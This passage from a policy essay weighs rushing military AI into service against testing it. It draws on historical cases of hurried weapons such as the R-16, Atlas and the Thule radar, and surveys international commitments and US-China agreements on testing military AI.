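Britain nevertheless had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17 when war broke out in 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016). Those extra ships came from its shipyards and budgets, not from a 34-month head start. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) describes the British navy's policy in the late nineteenth century, which was to let other countries experiment, judge the results, and then use Britain's huge shipbuilding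 industry to overtake them.

In 1905 that policy was becoming riskier, because the Americans and Japanese were also planning ships with only big guns. If such ships were coming anyway, Britain had reason to build one first. The same reasoning supports early work on AI weapons that rivals will clearly build anyway. It doesn't support skipping trials, which the Royal Navy still held during one of the fastest warship projects in history.

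### The R-7

The Soviet R-7, which set off the alarm over a missile gap, was far from ready when it first flew its full range in August 1957. Its dummy warhead broke up on re-entering the atmosphere. Crews needed hours to fuel the missile and could not leave it fuelled for long, because its liquid oxygen boiled away. Although the Soviet Union led in testing by more than a year, it had hardly any lead in fielding. The first American equivalent, Atlas, went on alert in the autumn of 1959, at about the same time as the R-7 entered regular service.

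The R-7 brought the Soviet Union great prestige and an excellent space rocket whose descendants still carry crews into orbit. But it also frightened the Americans into spending more on their own missiles. The best of these, Minuteman, was an original design that the US Air Force began to deploy in late 1962. It burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it in an underground silo and launch it within about a minute.

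The Americans mostly learned from the R-7 that a rival could build an intercontinental missile. The Soviets were right to field only a few R-7s, because building hundreds would have cost a fortune and the missile was out of date within five years.

### How long a lead in AI models lasts

Leads in AI models are much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a Chinese model with similar abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Zhipu's downloadable model took five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, which is within that range.

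These gaps are between models, but the lead that matters to troops is the gap in models plus the time the PLA needs to field a new one, minus the time the Pentagon needs. To use invented delays, suppose American models are seven months ahead and the PLA takes three months to field a new Chinese model. If the Pentagon takes one month, as Hegseth wants, American troops are nine months ahead. If testers spend four more months on each model, the Pentagon takes five months and American troops are five months ahead.

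Because new models keep coming, the extra testing would shrink the American lead but not end it. Whether four months of progress would be worth more than the testing depends on the task. A newer model might write much better software but be no better at telling a missile launcher from a milk lorry. If Chinese models caught up completely, though, the same five-month delay would leave American troops two months behind. That is a good reason to build faster test teams, and it gets stronger as the gap between the models narrows.

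AI differs from battleships in ways that could favour an early user. Engineers can update a thousand drones in days, whereas the British needed a year to improve their tanks, and every flight can produce data that a rival doesn't have. An army that fields a mediocre system, records its failures and corrects them every month could overtake one that spends the year on a better first version. To do this, the army must record failures honestly and use the system in conditions like those of the coming war, which peacetime rarely provides.

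Followers have advantages too. They learn from a rival's public success which methods are worth trying, much as Soviet physicists benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb could work. They can train their own models on the outputs of better ones. Once an army uses an AI weapon in battle, its enemy can also collect the wreckage and study what fools it. The German army made poor use of what it saw of British tanks on the Somme, but the PLA has studied the drone war in Ukraine closely and may learn more from what it sees.

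### When an early, unreliable weapon is worth having

A lead matters most if war comes while it lasts. If the chance of war is 0.5% a month, as in the earlier break-even calculation, there is about a 16% chance that war begins within a 34-month lead like *Dreadnought*'s and about a 3.4% chance that it begins within a seven-month lead. A government that plans to start a war can raise these chances by choosing the date, as Germany chose the day at Ypres.

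The United States would probably not choose the date of a war over Taiwan, so it has less to gain than an attacker from being briefly ahead. It has more to fear from being briefly behind, because China could attack during that time. This is probably the best argument for hurrying, and it applies more to defences than to attack drones. The argument is weaker if Chinese leaders doubt their own new weapon because it has been only lightly tested.

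The ship facing a swarm is the clearest case for an early system. Suppose its crew can stop 30% of the drones by hand and a half-tested defence would stop 60%. If war is close, the crew should have the new defence now, provided they can see when it fails, switch it off and go back to their guns. They also need a rough idea of how often it fails, so some testing has to come first. If it sometimes locks the guns or fires at a friendly helicopter, it could leave the ship worse off.

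Numbers and preparation also matter. Ten early drones would not stop an invasion, and if they were used in a minor clash, the enemy might learn how to defeat the next thousand. An army with only ten would usually do better to give them to a unit for hard exercises, where soldiers can find faults out of the enemy's sight. If it has a thousand drones, trained crews and a plan to exploit their success, it has more reason to accept a high failure rate, as long as the drones don't all fail for the same reason.

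Fielding first is much less likely to bring a lasting advantage with targeting software. A strike on the wrong target can look exactly like a strike on the right one until someone inspects the site, so officers may not learn from using the software that it is unreliable. The United States also seems to be ahead of China in this kind of AI, so it could spend several months testing each new version and probably still have the better system in the field.

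## Cold War weapons rushed into service and their accidents

During the Cold War, officials on both sides often felt they were too far behind to spend several more months on tests. They set a date for deployment, and engineers fitted in whatever tests they could. Some of the resulting weapons killed their own crews or would have failed in a war, while others were among the most valuable of the period.

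### The R-16 explosion and the submarine K-19

The Soviet Union needed a successor to the R-7 missile, which could not stay fuelled for long. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted the new R-16 to make its first flight before November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Crews fuelled the missile in late October, then found a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the tanks before making repairs, but that would have meant missing the anniversary. Nedelin kept people working around the fuelled missile and sat near it himself.

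On October 24, while the missile's batteries were live, technicians reset the device that sent commands to the engines. The second-stage engine ignited on the pad and burned through the first stage beneath it. The fire killed 78 people, including Nedelin, according to a state commission's count in 1994.

The deadline's role in the disaster is unusually clear. An electrical fault started the fire, but so many people died because Nedelin had kept them beside a fuelled missile to save time. Engineers reworked the electrical system, and the next R-16 flew more than three months later, so the shortcut probably lost more time than draining the tanks would have. The missile entered service later in 1961.

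Soviet leaders also hurried to match the American submarines that carried Polaris nuclear missiles. The first Soviet nuclear-powered missile submarine, K-19, joined the navy on November 12, 1960, three days before the first Polaris submarine left on patrol. K-19 carried three missiles with a range of about 650 km (400 miles), while the American submarine carried 16 with a range of about 2,200 km (1,400 miles).

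On July 4, 1961, one of the two reactors on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling water in the North Atlantic. The reactor had no emergency cooling system, so Captain Nikolai Zateyev had sailors weld one together inside the radioactive compartment. They prevented a worse accident, but eight men died within weeks. The navy then spent about two years replacing the reactors.

Haste is a plausible but unproven cause of the leak. According to one account, a welder let a drop of molten metal fall on a pipe during construction. According to another, workers tested the cooling circuit without a pressure gauge and put it under twice the permitted pressure. Either mistake can happen without a rushed schedule. The missing emergency system was a more basic failing, but it isn't clear whether the designers left it out to save time, space or money.

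### False alarms at Thule and Serpukhov-15

Within weeks of Sputnik's launch in October 1957, the US Air Force called for three giant radar stations to warn of Soviet missiles. It had shelved a similar plan two years earlier because of the cost. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, planners wanted the first station, at Thule in Greenland, by 1959 and later moved the date to the end of 1960. To finish on time, crews built some parts of the station while engineers were still developing them.

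The Air Force declared the Thule radar initially operational on October 1, 1960, before engineers had finished calibrating and checking it. Four days later the moon rose in front of the radar. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile, and the system mistook it for something much closer. The display at NORAD, the air defence headquarters in Colorado, went to level five, the highest level at the time. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), this indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty.

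Officers at NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computer had not predicted where any missiles would land. Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. But orbiting satellites and vehicles near the antennas set off more false alarms until engineers installed another fix in July 1961.

Haste explains part of this. NORAD was receiving warnings from a radar that engineers were still checking, and a few weeks of trial running would have exposed the problem with the moon. But Thule also lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, which Ray blames on a spending limit. The Air Force had asked for a system that could reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but Ray's summary of the requirements does not mention the moon, so testers who checked only those requirements could have missed the problem.

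The Soviet Union put its early-warning satellites into service in 1982, reportedly in a hurry to match an American system. On September 26, 1983, the satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command centre, suspected a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He waited for other evidence of an attack, and none came. The false alarm was caused by sunlight on high clouds that lined up with the satellites' orbits. Engineers later changed the system to compare such signals with those from a satellite in a different orbit.

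There is less evidence of haste in the Soviet case than at Thule. The Soviet Union had launched its first satellite of this kind in 1972, so engineers had ten years to work on the system before it went on duty. The alignment of sun, cloud and orbit was also rare enough that another year of tests might not have revealed the fault.

### Atlas missiles on alert before they were reliable

Fear of a missile gap helped set the schedule for Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. Engineers test-launched eight from Cape Canaveral in the first half of 1959, and six of the flights failed to meet most of their objectives, according to FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, an Air Force unit history. Crews were already building launch sites at several bases. The Air Force accepted the missile on September 1, and a general declared it operational about a week later. On October 31, three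 missiles with nuclear warheads went on alert in California, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009).

Many of the missiles might not have reached their targets. In 1960, the first five launches directed by the Air Force's own missile crews all failed, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down*. The Air Force then spent nine months improving procedures and training, until five launches in a row succeeded. This was weak evidence of reliability. A missile that works 70% of the time has a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of five straight successes, and a higher chance of such a run at some point if crews keep trying.

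The later Atlas F stood upright in underground silos. In 1963 and 1964, explosions destroyed four of the 72 silos. All four happened during exercises in which crews loaded liquid oxygen and rehearsed a launch. Simpson (2006), in *LOX and RP-1*, drew on Senate hearings to explain them:

- In June 1963, either contaminated oxygen or a broken bolt in a filter probably started a fire. The Air Force had taken over that silo shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and had not exercised it since.
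- In February 1964, fuel leaked, and a squadron commander cut the power to the fans and cooling pumps. An overheated diesel engine ignited the vapour.
- In March 1964, a crew kept a valve shut until the pressure forced out liquid oxygen at −297°F (−183°C). The cold snapped the steel cables that held the missile's platform. All seven earlier exercises at that silo had failed.
- In May 1964, oxygen probably leaked from a badly aligned pipe. Contractors had just finished modifying the silo to correct earlier faults.

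Haste probably contributed to the Atlas explosions, because the Air Force had put silos on alert before exercising them properly. However, investigators blamed errors and faulty parts, and the explosions came years after the first Atlas missiles went on alert. Nobody was hurt, and crews had removed the warheads beforehand. After each accident the Air Force changed its equipment or procedures, but it soon retired Atlas as a weapon in favour of Minuteman. Atlas rockets went on to launch astronauts and space probes, and 477 of all 576 Atlas launches succeeded.

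### The warhead on Polaris

After Sputnik, the US Navy moved the date for Polaris up from 1963 to 1960. It accepted a shorter range for the first missiles and, to save time, had shipbuilders cut an unfinished attack submarine in two and insert a section for 16 missiles. That submarine, USS *George Washington*, began its first patrol 37 months after Sputnik. Soviet forces had little chance of finding it, so Polaris gave the United States missiles that could survive a surprise attack.

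The W47 warhead that Polaris carried was much less successful. Designers found that an accident with its conventional explosives might set off a nuclear blast. They could not test a new design, because the United States had suspended nuclear tests in late 1958. Instead they put a neutron-absorbing wire in the core, and a motor would pull the wire out before detonation. But the wire could corrode and break, leaving the warhead a dud. By 1966, specialists thought about three-quarters of one model would fail. The United States then replaced or rebuilt the warheads.

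The Navy fired one Polaris with a live warhead, in May 1962, and it worked. One success in one trial shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. The deadline was partly responsible for the defect, since it put the W47 warhead into service while tests were banned. But the ban was a separate decision, and without it the designers might well have solved the problem on time.

The duds did no visible harm because Polaris deterred attacks as long as Soviet leaders believed it would work, whereas a ship's defence against a drone swarm has to work when the drones arrive.

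### USS *Thresher* and the rules that followed

On April 10, 1963, the American attack submarine USS *Thresher*, the first of a new deep-diving class, sank during a test dive with all 129 people aboard. It had just spent about nine months in a shipyard. A court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably burst and let in seawater, which would have damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Later tests on another submarine showed that ice could have blocked the compressed air the crew needed to surface.

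While *Thresher* was in the yard, workers checked 145 pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14% below standard. Checking the rest would have delayed the submarine's return to sea, and managers did not do it. If the sample was typical, more than 400 of roughly 3,000 joints were substandard.

However, this was a shipyard's schedule, only loosely connected to the rivalry with the Soviet Union. The Navy also never proved that a joint had failed, and some specialists think an electrical fault came first.

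The Navy responded with a certification programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof of the quality of every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it to surface. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not fully certified. Better designs and training probably account for some of the improvement. Even with the programme in place, the Navy built up its missile submarine fleet quickly, commissioning its 41st in 1967.

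### The U-2 and Corona

Some of the most hurried American projects were spying systems. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 in November 1954, and it flew over the Soviet Union less than 20 months later. Three CIA pilots died in U-2 crashes in 1956. But the plane's photographs helped show that the feared bomber gap did not exist, evidence that testing at home could not have provided.

Eisenhower approved the Corona spy satellite in early 1958. The first 13 launches returned no pictures. The 14th, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

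Hurrying is much safer when failures do little harm and are easy to see. Corona's frequent failures were tolerable because they killed nobody and were obvious when no film came back. Engineers could correct one fault and launch again within weeks. The W47's designers had no such signal, since a warhead with a corroded wire looked the same on a submarine as a good one.

### How often haste ends badly

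Famous accidents are a poor guide to the danger of haste. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that governments rushed 80 of 100 weapons programmes and that one in ten went badly wrong, whether rushed or not. Eight of the ten disasters would involve rushed programmes, even though rushing had not raised the risk. Equipment that was not rushed also fails. In March 1980, a Soviet rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk and killed 48 people, although that type of rocket had flown for 16 years with only one failure in flight.

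People also forget, or never learn about, rushed weapons that worked without incident. The CIA kept Corona secret until 1995, and the Soviet government hid the R-16 disaster for decades. Successes can also mislead, because governments often gave their most urgent projects the best engineers and a lot of money.

Comparing many programmes avoids some of these problems. The Congressional Budget Office study *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988) examined concurrency in 14 American weapons by measuring what share of the time for initial operational testing was scheduled after the Pentagon approved production.

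| Testing left until after approval | Weapons | Average unit cost, compared with plan | Average delay, compared with planned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 4 | 288% | 49% |
| 33% to 66% | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Less than 33% | 5 | 193% | 59% |

The most concurrent weapons went furthest over budget, but much of the difference comes from the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times what the Army had planned. Without it, the average for the most concurrent group falls to 208%, below that of the second group. Concurrency explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delays. Because there were so few weapons, the cost figures are compatible with concurrency having any effect from a slight benefit to considerable harm.

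Glass also cites a 1977 Pentagon review of 62 programmes, which found no link between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. He lists Polaris and Minuteman among the successes that other reviewers had cited. Earlier, though, the United States was already relying on Minuteman when its test record was 18 successes, four partial successes and six failures, according to Time's *The Lesson*.

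In Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal* (2011), Birchler, Christle and Groo examined 28 later programmes. They measured how much development money the Pentagon planned to spend in the same years as production money. Excluding one extreme case, production costs grew by about 110% on average where this planned overlap was under 30%, but by only about 50% where it was higher.

This doesn't prove that overlap saves money. Managers may plan more cautiously when a technology is difficult, so the difficulty itself may explain the differences in cost. Both studies measured costs rather than accidents, and both left out programmes that never reached the troops. Glass's 14 weapons therefore exclude DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun that the Pentagon cancelled in 1985 after buying 146.

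GAO has been much more critical. It reported in *Production of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) that programmes were starting production without doing the operational tests they had planned. *Weapons Acquisition* (1994) blamed early production for large stocks of unsatisfactory weapons. According to SpaceNews, GAO's auditors found the same practice in missile defence and traced it to a 2002 presidential order to field a system rapidly.

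More recently, GAO reported that the Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. Auditors often examine programmes because they are in trouble, so such examples have the same selection problem as famous accidents. In a broader count, GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a fast route, between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. GAO had earlier checked seven programmes that had completed this route and found that none was ready for production or fielding.

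The statistics and the audits are compatible. Some overlap between development and production may do little harm if engineers already understand the technology. If they don't, starting production early may not even deliver the weapon sooner. For AI, this supports speeding up familiar uses, such as software that transcribes radio messages, more than rushing a drone that chooses targets under jamming.

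### What carries over to AI

Engineers can update drones far faster than the Air Force could send people and parts to 72 silos. But repairs can also cause accidents, as probably happened in the May 1964 explosion.

Identical software also makes each accident more disruptive. The four silos exploded for different reasons, so one explosion did not mean the others were about to explode. But if a flaw shared by every drone makes one attack an ambulance, a careful commander would have to ground them all or return to an older version until engineers found the cause. Grounding them could leave a brigade without drones in the middle of a battle, even if the repair took only an hour.

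The Atlas exercises could be a model for safer testing after a weapon is fielded. Crews removed the warheads, watched the silos by television camera and withdrew when something went wrong, so the Air Force lost missiles but no people. An army could have ordinary units fly unarmed drones against decoys and jamming, and record every target the software would have attacked.

AI that warns of attacks can also run alongside an older system before officers rely on it. At Thule, a month-long trial would have exposed the radar to the moon's full cycle. A trial that short would be much less likely to catch a rare fault like the one Petrov faced. A fault that appears once a year on average has about an 8% chance of appearing in a one-month trial.

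People with a few minutes to think caught both false alarms. The officers at NORAD noticed that the computer had not predicted any impacts, and Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Neither check required much knowledge of the software. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a target may not have time for such a check, and when a drone needs no approval, there may be no one to make it.

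## International commitments on testing military AI

No government can count on its rival's officers to catch every false alarm, so each has an interest in how well the other tests its military AI. Since 2019, governments have agreed on several joint texts about military AI. Most mention testing, but none specifies how much is enough or provides for inspections. The only legally binding duty relevant to testing predates the technology by decades.

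| Text | What states agreed to on testing | United States | China | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | Determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal | Not a party | Party | Yes |
| UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | Make risk assessment part of design and testing | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| The Hague Call to Action (2023) | Recognise that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
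| Political Declaration (2023) | Test military AI rigorously throughout its life | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | Keep discussing test protocols | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action (2026) | Promote robust testing and write it into purchasing rules | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No |

### The duty to review new weapons

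Additional Protocol I is a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, including China and Russia. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules.

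China therefore has the stronger legal duty on paper. But each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them. No Chinese review of an AI weapon appears to be public.

Article 36 does not mention tests, though lawyers need test results for the legal review it requires. How much evidence they need depends on where the army means to use the weapon. A few dozen trials might be enough to approve a drone for an empty stretch of desert, but far too few for a city. The article sets no threshold for when a retrained network counts as a new weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only recommends targets, which leaves much the same gap as the Pentagon's directive.

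### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. The State Department called it a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, but China had not.

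The endorsing states agreed that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The requirement for well-defined uses is demanding for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single use to test it against. An army following the declaration would have to separately approve such a model for drafting memos and for ranking targets.

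The declaration is much weaker on verification. Its endorsers promised documentation that "their relevant defense personnel" could audit, which means each military audits itself. They also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in two pages, and each state decides what it means.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

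The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in the same month. At the first, in The Hague, 57 states endorsed a Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. These states recognised that adopting AI too late may bring "a military disadvantage", while adopting it too early, without sufficient testing, may cause "inadvertent harm" (REAIM, 2023). The American and Chinese governments therefore both acknowledged the two risks at issue in the present dispute, but they did not agree on how to weigh one against the other.

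At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 61 of the 96 countries attending endorsed a Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. On testing, the endorsing countries committed only to further discussions, including on rigorous test protocols. They also pledged to keep humans in control of every action concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media reported in *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

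The third summit, at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, produced the most detailed text on testing but won the least support. REAIM (2026) invited states to include testing in their doctrine and purchasing rules, match it to each system's benefits and risks, and limit each system to the uses they had tested it for. It also invited them to conduct legal reviews and keep records, including a way to report incidents. All of this is voluntary, and states would share information about their methods only "where consistent with national security".

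Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the REAIM summit signed its joint declaration on the day. Strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate, Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told her that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while adversaries did not. The declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

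The number of endorsers later reached 45, including Ukraine, South Korea and Japan, according to the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Ukraine depends on drones to survive, so it has more reason than most countries to object to a commitment that might slow it down. Its endorsement is some evidence that its government did not expect this commitment to do so.

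### Talks at the United Nations

The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are the slowest, but they are the only ones that might produce a new treaty. The CCW has 128 parties and separate binding protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One was that risk assessment should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any such weapon. The principles are not binding and set no standard, but few other texts on testing have the support of all three countries.

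The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At their November 2026 review conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

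*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the UN talks. Diplomats changed "protocol" to "framework protocol" and then to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same result. The parties will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding.

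Much of the argument in Geneva was about human control and which weapons to prohibit. A treaty that banned certain weapons might include few requirements for testing the rest, and a well-supervised drone can still be badly tested.

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. It adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, and used the second to call for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, RSIS reports.

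### China's diplomatic position

China set out its general position on military AI in a December 2021 paper to the CCW. China asked countries to keep weapons under human control, manage military AI according to its level of risk, and avoid immature technology that could cause serious harm. It also asked major powers not to seek absolute military superiority. Read literally, the point about immature technology is an argument against fielding under-tested AI. But the paper included no test for maturity, and a limit on seeking superiority suits a country that thinks it is behind.

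China has also said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its papers for the CCW talks list the features of such a weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it would keep learning in ways its makers did not expect. An attack drone that can be recalled and does not learn after deployment would fall outside that definition, so China could support the ban and keep building such drones.

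China would rather make rules through the UN than in forums its rivals lead. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reports that at The Hague, China recommended working through the UN while the United States presented its own framework. This preference may explain China's refusals to sign better than any objection to the contents does. In September 2024 it declined to sign the Seoul text, which included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi Jinping accepted much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden.

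### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to The Star. The understanding doesn't cover the software that informs those decisions. If a leader ordered a launch because badly tested warning software had falsely reported an attack, neither side would have broken the understanding, because a human would have made the decision.

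The two governments went further on accidents in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which match closely except that the White House uses President Trump's name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

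As published, the channel covers AI incidents in general. Neither government has defined an incident, so it is unclear whether a drone that strays into another navy's formation would count. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were still setting up the channel, which would let either promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is also unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

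Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China confirms this, it would extend the nuclear understanding to a huge range of ordinary military decisions, but it would still not cover testing. "Involved" could mean studying each target for an hour or pressing a button every twenty seconds. At the same gathering, Trump had vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). He seems more willing to make a deal with Xi than to accept rules from a larger group.

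### Why nobody can check

If the United States and China promised each other to test every armed drone in realistic conditions, the Pentagon could show that it had kept the promise by sharing its test results with Beijing. The results might show, for example, that a drone finds 95% of tanks in the open but only 40% of those under a certain kind of net at dusk. Chinese analysts would learn that the Americans had tested seriously, but also that China could hide more of its tanks from the drone by using that net.

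A summary of test results reveals less about a weapon than the full records would, but it is also weaker evidence that the weapon was tested well. "Three hundred flights, three failures" might describe a hard trial against jamming and decoys, or an easy one over parked tanks in clear summer weather. Foreign inspectors who watched a test could see how hard it was, but engineers can load different software the next morning. Inspectors under the Cold War missile treaties had an easier job because the missiles they counted did not change from one day to the next.

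Cryptography offers a partial solution. A government can compute a hash of its test records and a copy of the software. The hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the files. The government gives it to its rival, who can't use it to reconstruct the records. If the drone later kills someone by accident, the government can open the files to an investigator both sides trust, who recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them. This would prove that the records existed before the accident, but not that the testers wrote them honestly. States have not adopted the idea in any of the texts above.

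For now, any agreement on testing has to work without inspection. States could agree on methods, publish their standards, or warn each other when something goes wrong.

### Twenty-two practices for testing

The most specific text on testing comes from people who cannot commit a government. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts finished a white paper in December 2024 after meeting in a track 2 dialogue, an unofficial dialogue that in this case was between academics. They drew up 22 model practices, which CNAS summarises. People from Russia and elsewhere, including former officials, had joined earlier meetings.

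Fifteen are about how to test. Testers should use data from conditions as close as possible to those the system will meet, and cover harsh conditions, rare cases and fail-safe modes. They should test the system's parts, the whole system, and people and machines working together. A test plan should specify how far the testers will rely on simulation and how they will check the simulation, especially if an enemy is likely to deceive the system. It should also identify the catastrophic errors the system could make, above all in strategic command and control. Before an army moves a system to a new setting, it should look again for hazards. Language models need special attention.

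The other seven are for governments, which should share lessons, make parts of their testing processes public, and consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". They should also consider which of the practices could become binding and how to enforce them. Until they have more experience with military AI, they should follow the precautionary principle, which the experts explain as "caution, pause, and review". That principle is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

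The summary sets no pass marks or minimum number of trials, so an army could follow most of the list with 30 flights or with 3,000. The list is good evidence that specialists from rival countries can agree on what a sound test looks like, but not that either army runs one. It might still be useful in practice in China, where engineers had complained that they had no agreed standards for testing intelligent weapons.

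Better testing methods could help China build better drones. That is a serious objection to sharing methods for attack drones, but a weak one for warning software and armed peacetime patrols, where Americans gain if Chinese systems make fewer mistakes. Sharing a method also reveals much less than sharing a result. For example, a Chinese tester could learn that Americans plant out-of-date entries among practice targets without learning how many of them American officers miss.

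Publishing standards poses even less risk to secrets, and both countries have already published some. Engineers, auditors and legislators in each country can hold their own military to these standards, though the standards don't prove that anyone does the tests.

### Collisions at sea

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer scraped hulls with Soviet ships twice in two days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, refrain from aiming guns or missiles at passing ships in mock attacks, and use agreed signals to show what they were doing. The navies also had to report collisions and other incidents to each other through their attachés, and their officers had to meet every year to review complaints.

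The agreement did not limit the number of ships or involve inspectors. Dangerous encounters became rarer after it began, although relations were also warming at the time. But the encounters did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the American ships had a right to be there.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement is attractive because it could regulate behaviour that both sides can see. If the American and Chinese navies agreed to keep armed drones at least a few kilometres from each other's ships in peacetime, a badly tested Chinese drone would have fewer chances to mistake a sharp turn for an attack. The Americans would not need to know how China had tested it.

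A drone will still go astray sooner or later, and the other side will want to know whether it was an accident. Suppose a Chinese drone hits an American destroyer and the American commander thinks there is a 20% chance that it malfunctioned. Beijing sends a message calling it a malfunction. If China would send that message after 90% of accidents but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises to

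$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

If China also grounds every drone of that type after sending the message, the chance that the incident was an accident rises again, to about 92%, assuming China would do this after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. An attacker can easily send a false message, so an incident agreement would be more useful if it specified what a government should do after an accident as well as whom it should call.

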